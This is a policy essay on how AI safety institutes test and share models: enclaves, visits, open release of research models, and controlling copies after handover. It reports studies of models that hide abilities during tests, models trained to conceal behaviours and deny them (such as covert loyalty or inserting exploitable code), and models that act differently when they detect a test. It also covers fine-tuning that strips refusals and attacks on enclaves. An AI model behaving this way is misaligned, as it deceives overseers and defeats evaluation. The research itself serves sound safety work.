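Testers can also travel to the developer, or to an institute that already holds the model. The host vets them beforehand, and the two sides agree on what the visitors may take home. The visitors then work in what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a clean room, a physical or digital environment cut off from the outside for analysing sensitive information. There they can question the model, fine-tune it, and record its internal activity. The host checks their notes and results before they leave. The host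 can normally see anything they load onto its machines, including their questions.

Sending testers to one host institute would suit a large joint test. Six teams could use the same copy of the model, and a small institute would pay for flights but not for a secure server room. Foreign testers could also do more than translate and score, the recorded role of Canada and Kenya so far.

During a longer stay, testers can see things that they can't see through an account. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for outside testers who work inside a developer with the same access as employees. Some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo has an interest in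 the conclusion, because it tests models for deception and is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator. Even so, a test of the finished model does come too late to catch either problem.

Developers have accepted part of this argument. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and the evaluation group METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

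Foreign government testers will find it harder to get such access than private assessors. A company may hesitate to let another state's officials read its internal documents, especially if that state also supports a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes one remedy, the clean team, whose members see confidential material but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. The company's home government can also block access during a visit, as the American letter of June 2026 did by barring foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad.

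### How a secure enclave works

In both arrangements so far, the holder can usually read the test questions. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read, allows testing with both the model and the questions kept secret. The main reason to want one is that test questions can leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

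At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can check the chip's signature. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so anyone who copied the memory would get only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

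Encryption doesn't protect the test questions if the program inside the enclave sends them to the developer. Both sides need attestation, which is proof, signed by the hardware, of which program is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. An institute can build the same software from its published source code and check that the hashes match. The institute puts a new random number in each request so that nobody can answer with an old report.

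Developers may not want to show a tester all the code that runs their model. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, a developer can black out parts of the code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

| | Remote access | Visiting testers | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the weights | Holder's servers | Host's servers | Encrypted memory of an agreed machine |
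| Who can read the questions | Tester and holder | Visitors and usually the host | Tester |
| Who can read the answers | Tester and holder | Visitors and usually the host | Whoever the agreement names |
| Who can stop the test | Holder | Host | Whoever runs the machine |

### A test between Britain and Singapore

Suppose the British institute has fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to be better at hacking, and Singapore's institute has 500 unpublished questions that would help show how dangerous the result is. Britain won't send the model, and Singapore won't reveal the questions. They could still run the test with PySyft, software the non-profit OpenMined makes for this purpose. Both institutes have taken part in pilots of it.

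1. The institutes sign an agreement that identifies the model file by its hash and names the scoring program. It also lists the only results that may leave the enclave: the overall score, the score on each topic, and the number of answers the program couldn't read.
2. Britain starts an enclave on a machine in London with one Nvidia H100 chip. The model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Britain therefore stores the weights at one byte each, which leaves about 10 gigabytes for running the model, and uses public questions to measure how much accuracy this costs.
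3. Britain supplies ordinary Llama as a stand-in for its model, and Singapore supplies a few harmless questions. Each side writes its code against the other's stand-in.
4. Each institute asks the enclave for an attestation and compares the hashes with those of software it has built itself. The attestation includes a public key that belongs to this enclave alone.
5. Britain encrypts the weights with that key and Singapore encrypts the questions, and both send their files. The enclave computes the hash of the weights and stops if it differs from the one in the agreement.
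6. Both institutes read and approve the code. The model then answers the 500 questions, and the program scores the answers.
7. The enclave signs the results together with the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, sends them to both institutes, and shuts down.

Singapore gets a score for a model it never held, and Britain learns how its model performed without seeing the test questions. If the score looks wrong, it is hard to find out why, because nobody can read the transcripts. The teams in the Network's first exercise found their mistakes by reading transcripts together.

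A practice run would be safer than letting Singapore read the answers, which would send a dangerous model's advice on hacking across the border. The institutes could first run the whole test on public questions about harmless subjects and share every transcript. Faults like those in the first exercise would show up on almost any questions. The institutes could then share only the scores from the secret run.

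### What the pilots measured

Three published trials have tried parts of this procedure.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | OpenMined, the UK institute, Anthropic | University of Cambridge researchers | Google, OpenMined, Singapore's institute, AVERI, MLCommons |
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B at lower precision | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | 5 rows from a biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unpublished prompts |
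| Hardware | Nvidia H100, Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processor, Amazon's cloud | One Nvidia H100, Google's cloud |
| Published measurements | Time to agree and run | Speed, price, accuracy | None of its own |

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and the five rows stood in for the British institute's confidential questions. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds went to moving the files, running the model and returning the results. People spent the rest of the time reaching agreement, which would take much longer with a dangerous model and two governments' lawyers. A five-row test on a public model is too small to show how well the method protects anything.

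The Cambridge trial, reported in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), is the most informative about how much enclaves slow a model down. It used enclaves without a graphics chip, the kind of processor that normally runs language models. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 2.04 on an ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores, so the enclave itself reduced speed by about 10%. A graphics chip without an enclave produced 202 tokens a second.

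Their summary gives the enclave's price as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. They measured a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the chip, a ratio of about 48. Both sums are small. If the 500 answers in the British and Singaporean example averaged 1,000 tokens, they would cost $29 in the enclave and 60 cents on the chip. The delay is more serious, since the same answers would take more than three days in the enclave instead of 41 minutes, and those speeds were measured with a model about a ninth the size of the one in the example.

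Newer enclaves include the graphics chip and should remove most of that delay. The reports on the 2024 and 2026 pilots put the remaining slowdown below 5%, but both take the figure from other work, and the 2026 report's source is an Nvidia blog post. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a graphics chip might cost five times as much as ordinary use. The true figure probably depends on the model and on how much data moves in and out, so an institute should measure it before planning a test around it.

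The 2026 pilot was the first to protect assets that both sides wanted to keep secret. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had processed, on subjects including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Staff of AVERI, an auditing research institute, encrypted the prompts, ran the test and judged the answers. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. The pilot showed that the method worked, but none of the organisations published scores.

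Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report is more qualified. Removing Google's private code from the software was too much work for the project, so AVERI accepted that the testers couldn't inspect everything. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation. An enclave's security depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not working together against the user, and here the operator was also the party that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Google very probably kept its word, but Singapore had to trust the company more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

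NIST, the parent agency of the American institute, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both a developer's model and another party's data. If the American, British and Singaporean institutes become familiar with the same software, they will have less to negotiate before each test.

### What an enclave doesn't protect against

The most serious gap is protection against physical attack. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of current Intel and AMD processors. With access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered secret keys and could forge attestations. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against such attacks. Schnabl and colleagues had relied on encrypted memory to stop an attacker with physical access, which now looks too optimistic.

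The side with the dangerous model should keep the enclave machine, in a guarded room that both sides can inspect. If the British institute sends encrypted weights to an enclave in another country, that country's intelligence service can take the machine apart to try to extract them. If the enclave stays in London, the British could in principle attack it to read Singapore's questions. That would spoil the test, but it is less dangerous than the theft of weights that can help somebody attack a power grid.

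An enclave's security also depends on its software. A bug in any layer could let data out, and attestation would not catch it, because matching hashes show only that nobody has changed the program. Somebody still has to read the code carefully enough to know that it is safe.

A developer could also load a weaker model than the one it plans to release. Schnabl and colleagues address this by recording the hash of the tested model in a public log. When the developer later serves the model from an enclave, users can check that the hash matches. Few developers serve their models that way now, but a government could ask for the hash of the released file and compare the two itself.

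Finally, the largest models don't fit in an enclave like the one in the 2026 pilot, which used a single H100 chip. Llama 3.1 405B needs eleven. Trask and colleagues describe secure clusters of many chips as the next step. Until somebody demonstrates such a cluster, an institute can use an enclave for a small model or one stored at reduced precision, but will need remote access or a visit to test other models.

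### Which tests need the weights

Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators need and get direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but that developers tend to give this access only to people with close ties to them, such as employees. These tests include reading a model's internal activity and altering it while the model runs. A foreign institute unable to run them could miss something important.

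A dangerous model might deliberately do badly on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the British institute, tested whether evaluators could notice. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, two of which hid abilities during tests. A second team had to work out which ones were hiding abilities.

At first the second team could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. It judged only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. Questioning alone was unreliable, and internal activity gave better clues but also false alarms. When the team could fine-tune the models, a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities. But some honest models also improved, so the team still judged only two of the five correctly.

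This result is better for measuring danger than the score suggests. An institute mainly wants to know what a model can do, and fine-tuning showed this in every case. Whether the model was hiding the ability matters less. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities may be easier to recover from models built to hide them than from models that learned to do so on their own, and that ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few for reliable error rates.

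In contrast, *AuditBench* found that tools that read a model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best methods that work from outside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it wouldn't admit to, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts and didn't look inside the model being tested.

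One study looked for hidden abilities and the other for hidden habits, so their results don't really conflict. The agent in *AuditBench* was also poor at using some of its tools, and a skilled person might learn more from the model's internal activity. The best outside tools needed more access than a public chat window gives, such as the ability to write the start of the model's answer or have it continue plain text. The developer has to give the tester this access.

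Apollo Research (2026) gives another reason to examine a model's internal activity. Some models can now tell a test from real use and may behave better when they notice a test. If a model does this, more questions of the same kind won't reveal the problem, but its internal activity might.

The tester can use all of these methods without having a copy of the model. The holder can fine-tune the model on examples the tester sends, then let the tester query the result. The new weights stay on the holder's machines, which matters because fine-tuning may have made the model more dangerous.

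Internal activity is harder to provide over a network. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, sending all of them takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a test of a million tokens. That is more than nine times the size of the model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes. It makes more sense for the tester to send the analysis program to the model, on site or in an enclave, and get back only the results.

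| Test | Access the tester needs | Best arrangement without a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets and agent tasks | Inputs and outputs | Remote access |
| Attacks on safeguards | Inputs and outputs, safeguards on | Remote access |
| Help with a dangerous task | Inputs and outputs, safeguards off | Remote access with logs, or a visit |
| Hidden habits | Control over how answers begin | Remote access with extra controls |
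| Hidden abilities | Fine-tuning | Training on the holder's machines |
| Internal activity | A program running beside the model | A visit or an enclave |
| New detection methods | Months of open-ended experiments | A long visit |

Research on new methods is the best reason to want a copy. Researchers often don't know in advance what they will want to change, and having to ask a host to approve every experiment would slow them down a lot. But they can do most of this research on misaligned models built from open weights (case 4), as both studies did, and later apply the resulting methods to a closed-weight model.

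### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised to give evaluators access. The distinction between access and evidence applies to every arrangement here. An institute can run a good test through an account, and having the weights does not guarantee one.

In the Cambridge trial, the model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while a full-precision version on a graphics chip scored 58.9%. The researchers attributed the gap to the lower precision and the shorter text the model could take in. The reduced model scored about the same outside the enclave, so the enclave itself didn't cause the gap. The attestation correctly certified the lower score, but a reader who took the signature as proof of quality would have underestimated the full-precision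 model by more than seven points.

Time limits have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with so little time may not find the right prompts, in which case a low score reflects only what the team managed in that time.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure results reveal much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Testers face both problems whether they use a model through an account or have their own copy.

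Institutes can check whether an arrangement is good enough for a particular test. Before examining an unknown model remotely, a team could use the same account, controls and time limit on a model with a hidden ability that the organisers know about. If the team misses that ability, it shouldn't report that the unknown model has no hidden abilities, and the host would have a specific reason to offer deeper access.

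## Publishing research models openly

An institute can already download a model with a known hidden behaviour and test its methods on it. Researchers have put dozens of misaligned research models on public servers, and supporters of open publication want institutes to share many more this way. Anyone could then check a published finding on the model itself. An institute in Nairobi would get the same file on the same day as one in London. Neither would need a licence, since even the American control on model weights, now withdrawn, exempted published weights. The main objection is that nobody can take a published model back.

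### A public set of misbehaving models

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, contains 56 Llama models. They cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching a behaviour and two ways of training the model to deny it. Some of the behaviours are harmless, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Others would be serious in a real product, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing exploitable flaws into code for training other AI systems.

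Half of the models learned from sample conversations. The rest learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictitious model, PRISM-4, that had shown the behaviour in tests. Instructions at the start of each conversation told Llama that it was PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the team trained them further on conversations with the confessions edited out.

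The release includes the models, their training data, the programs that produced both, and the AI agent that investigates the models. It also includes smaller versions built on Qwen 3 14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of these takes up 28 gigabytes and fits easily on a single rented chip, so Kenya's institute could run it for a few dollars an hour.

One ingredient, the safeguards-removed version of Claude (case 2) that acted out the behaviours, isn't public. The team published the sample conversations, so others can rebuild the misaligned models (case 4) without access to the more dangerous model that helped to make them.

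*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that another team has already used the release to check the models. Before trying a new detection method, the team screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, and the detection method worked on all seven.

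Without that check, the second team might have blamed its method for failing to find behaviours that the models barely showed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more than ordinary Llama did, which is an easier test to pass. The second team could apply a harder test without asking anyone's permission.

Publishing the models makes them less useful for testing people. Anyone who has read the list of 14 behaviours knows what to look for, and an AI agent trained on text that includes the list may know too. Institutes could avoid this problem by using the published programs to build models with new behaviours, and releasing those models after the test.

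### Whether a recipe is enough

Supporters also argue that withholding a model is pointless once its makers have explained how they trained it. That is true of AuditBench, because reproducing one of its models would probably cost hundreds of dollars, even with several failed attempts. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per conversation, the 6,000 conversations for one behaviour come to 12 million tokens. Training Llama on them takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or three and a half hours on one H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed.

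Recipes are less reliable when the misbehaviour is a side effect. In 2025 researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that they also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models that became misaligned in this way after training on material about medicine, finance and sport. Each model answered 168 prompts outside its training subject, eight times each. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the finance model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%.

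*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found the effect to be much rarer. Only two became consistently misaligned, and the effect was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion weights. Models learned their assigned task before they began to misbehave, and in most cases stopping training early prevented the misbehaviour while keeping over 90% of task performance.

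These results are consistent, since the effect depends on the base model and the length of training. A second team that follows a recipe with a different base model, or stops training a little sooner, may get a well-behaved model and wrongly conclude that the original finding was false. If the first team publishes its weights, everyone can examine the same model. Unreliable recipes therefore weaken the claim that withholding a model is pointless, but they also strengthen the case for publishing models that are safe to publish.

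### The models OpenAI kept back

OpenAI withheld a more dangerous kind of model in August 2025. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it wanted to know how much harm a skilled attacker could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars of computing time, who could fine-tune such a model but not build one from scratch.

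They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then tried to make it more capable in biology and hacking, so the resulting models are capability-raised models (case 3). For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, to answer questions from public and internal datasets, and to find errors that OpenAI's closed-weight model o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

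The biology model improved a lot, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking model barely improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and like o3 it failed on all five simulated networks unless it had hints.

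OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach that level either. OpenAI then published the ordinary gpt-oss weights, the test results and an outline of the method, but not the weights of the fine-tuned models.

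OpenAI was judging whether its own product was safe to release, and because it kept the fine-tuned models secret, outsiders can't repeat the tests on them. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and incomplete. For example, it contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. OpenAI could reduce the problem of secrecy without publishing anything, by giving a foreign institute remote access to the fine-tuned models.

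It is also unclear how much protection the secrecy gave. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which a competent team could do for itself, and unrestricted versions of several open-weight models were already online. Six months later, the public had better models to start from. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2026, roughly matches o3, the closed model that OpenAI used for comparison, on an index of general ability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and o3 scores 147.3, a difference well within the margin of error, though the index doesn't measure skill with pathogens.

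### How far behind open models are

Withholding a dangerous model loses most of its value once a public model can do the same things. The lag between the best closed-weight and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

Earlier that month, the American institute, then called CAISI, had reached a longer estimate, judging DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered another Chinese open-weight model. The British institute, AISI, tested both models that month for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, but only on hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added an estimate for hacking based on the newer GLM-5.3.

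| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | The best on each day | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
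| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the spread. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is only about two months behind. It solved 74% of a public set of programming problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, knowingly or not. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short.

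The estimates also define "level" differently. Epoch recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test scores and counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grows from four months to six.

CAISI compared the models using a method from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit the results if the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was released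 eight months earlier.

How far behind a model is also depends on the subject. CAISI found GLM-5.2 to be further behind in general than in hacking. GLM-5.2 did better on short hacking tasks than on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Six to eight months is the better estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability, because the longer estimates rely less on tests that developers could have prepared for. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the lag is longer when those models are counted.

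An average score can also hide whether a model can complete the most dangerous step. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, after its launch but before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But none of Kimi K3's 41 attempts ran the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack once in ten tries. The institutes published their findings only four days before the planned release of the weights.

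### What defenders can do with a few months

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. On that timescale, a four-month lag before attackers have a similar model without safeguards is valuable, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and repair flaws. A company that installs updates every month has four chances to apply those repairs during the lag, while a hospital that can update its scanners only once a year may have none.

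Price also affects how much protection the lag gives. One run of the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. At the developers' own prices, AISI put the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. V4 Pro got less far through the network, and repeated attempts on a real network would attract attention. Repeated searches for flaws in downloaded source code would not.

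Defenders can use open-weight models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both are probably right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

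Delaying publication is less useful in biology, where there is no patch to install. It might be reasonable to publish a hacking model after defenders have had time to repair the flaws it can find, but time alone wouldn't make it safe to publish a model trained to help with pathogens.

### Which models to publish

Open publication is easiest to justify for a small misaligned research model (case 4) whose base model is already public. Researchers need many such models, and a thief gains little from one. Before publishing a model, its developers should check it for added dangerous skills and confirm that it shows the behaviour it is labelled as having.

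An institute has no right to publish an unreleased frontier model (case 1). If the developer plans an open-weight release, the institutes should get to test the model early enough for a bad result to change the plan, and four days would hardly be enough.

Whether to publish a safeguards-removed model (case 2) depends on the base model. Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes few resources and many people have done it, so another public copy adds little danger. Publishing a safeguards-removed version of a closed frontier model would permanently make the model's full abilities public.

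A capability-raised model (case 3) and its fine-tuning file should stay unpublished, even if the base model is open. The lag is a poor guide to how long the secret would last, because it measures how quickly large companies improve general-purpose models, and they may never train one on the same specialised material. Researchers can still publish scores and an outline of the method, as OpenAI did, and let vetted testers use the model remotely.

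The training data for such a model can be more dangerous than the weights. A fine-tuning file is tied to one base model, but somebody with the data can reuse it on a better open-weight model released later. Some of OpenAI's biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have, according to Wallace and colleagues. A rule that covered only weights would let an institute send that dataset abroad, but not the much less reusable file trained on it. Expert-written answers about handling pathogens therefore need the same protection as the model.

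For misaligned models, the method is the bigger worry. The AuditBench programs could help somebody train a secret loyalty into a commercial model and make it deny having one. On the hardest AuditBench models, none of the detection tools improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Publishing these programs was still right, because testers can't improve their tools without difficult examples, and the behaviours in the set are mild. If a team finds a way to hide a dangerous behaviour that no institute can detect, it should show the institutes the method and give them time to look for a test that detects it before publishing.

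## Whether a copy can be controlled after handover

An institute that sends a model's weights privately to a partner abroad expects the partner to keep the file to itself, use it only for the agreed test and then delete it. But once the partner has a copy it can read, no outsider can confirm that it has done any of these things. The sender can retain some control by encrypting the weights so that they run only on particular chips. Otherwise, it should send only what it could accept the partner keeping permanently.

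### Weighing a chemical and copying a file

Inspectors can check a stock of ricin by subtraction. If a laboratory received 10 grams and its experiments used up 4, it should have 6 left. An inspector can weigh the bottle and sample the contents in case somebody has swapped them. The laboratory might exaggerate what its experiments used, but any ricin it sends abroad still reduces its own stock.

Copying a model leaves the original intact, and running it does not use it up. An inspector who finds the model on the expected server can confirm that one copy exists, but not how many others there are.

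Copying is also quick. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary in a data centre, moves it in about 13 minutes.

The file that makes a public model misbehave is much smaller than the model itself. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes two such files for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with about 14 billion weights. One holds a single rank-1 correction, made up of two tables that are each one number wide. The other corrects many of the model's tables at rank 32. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also uses rank 32, on seven tables in every layer, and its training runs took 20 to 75 minutes each on one chip.

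A correction of rank *r* to a table with *m* rows and *n* columns holds *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. In each of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers, the rows and columns of those seven tables add up to 89,600. A rank-32 file holds 32 × 89,600 × 48, or about 138 million, numbers and takes up 275 megabytes at two bytes per number. A rank-1 correction to one of the largest tables, 5,120 by 13,824, holds 18,944 numbers and takes up 38 kilobytes, less than most photographs. The same calculation gives the figure for Llama 3.3 70B.

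| File | Size | Time on a 10-gigabit link | Time on a 100-megabit home connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Rank-32 file for Llama 3.3 70B | 828 megabytes | 0.7 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Rank-32 file for Qwen2.5-14B | 275 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Rank-1 file for Qwen2.5-14B | 38 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.003 seconds |

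In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent, which is reasonable for the terabyte file. The withdrawn American rule on weights favoured connections too slow to carry a model out within six months, which for one terabyte means about 63 kilobytes a second. At that speed, the rank-32 Qwen file would get out in 72 minutes and the rank-1 file in less than a second, so speed limits do little to protect a fine-tuning file. That weak protection matters little for a misaligned research model (case 4), but a file that teaches a public model to design pathogens (case 3) can be just as small.

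### Passing the model on

A ban on retransfer, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, is the hardest condition to check. The recipient and the third party would both want to hide a breach, and the sender would notice nothing missing. The sender would probably find out only if the model turned up in public or an informant came forward.

Models have leaked even when their developers chose who received them. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

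Before handover, a sender can prepare to identify leaked copies by recording the model's hash or adding a watermark. A hash can identify only an unaltered copy. A watermark is harder to remove. To add one, the sender trains the model to give an odd answer to a few secret prompts, then later tries those prompts on any suspicious model, even over a network. Heavy fine-tuning may still remove the watermark. If every copy carries the same watermark, the sender can identify the original model but not the recipient whose copy leaked.

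The sender can trace a leaked copy to one recipient by giving each institute a slightly different file. Suppose it picks 1,000 weights and nudges each one up or down by a tiny amount, using a different random pattern for each institute. The file sent to the French institute matches the French pattern in all 1,000 places and any other institute's pattern in about 500. If later changes reverse a tenth of the nudges, the file still matches the French pattern in 900 places, while another institute's pattern would rarely match in more than 550 by chance. Two institutes that compared their files would find only the nudges that differ between them, which are about half of the total. If they reset each of those up or down at random, the resulting file would still match each of their patterns in about 750 places.

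Storing the weights at lower precision might erase a fingerprint made of very small changes, and larger changes might alter the test scores. More fundamentally, the sender needs a leaked copy to examine, and a government that secretly kept one would never let it be found. A match also can't show whether the institute gave the file away or had it stolen. The sender made every marked file, so it could even leak one itself and blame the recipient. Fingerprints are therefore mainly useful for making honest partners more careful.

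### Using the model for something else

An access log records who ran the model and when, so it can expose an employee who uses the model at night for a private project. If each entry goes to the sender immediately, the recipient can't change it later. But the recipient runs the machine that writes the log, and running a copy on a second machine adds no entries to the log.

Even a test done in good faith produces information that could be misused. Transcripts of a hacking test may contain attacks that work, and staff who study a model closely may learn how its developer built it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that people can pass on some of this know-how in a brief conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they are a single digital object. An agreement can restrict what testers do with their knowledge, but the sender cannot take that knowledge back.

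The recipient's own government may also want the model. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Institutes need help from their national cyber agencies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has helped AISI secure its tests. That help makes theft by outsiders less likely, but a foreign sender might reasonably ask which government staff can access the weights.

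### Deleting the model

Ordinary deletion often removes only the computer's record of where a file is, so the receiving institute should overwrite or destroy the drive. The sender's officials could watch this and be certain that the drive no longer holds the model, but they still wouldn't know whether there was an automatic backup, or a lower-precision version that a tester made to save memory. RAND lists extra copies with weaker protection as one route for stealing weights, and an institute may have such copies without acting in bad faith.

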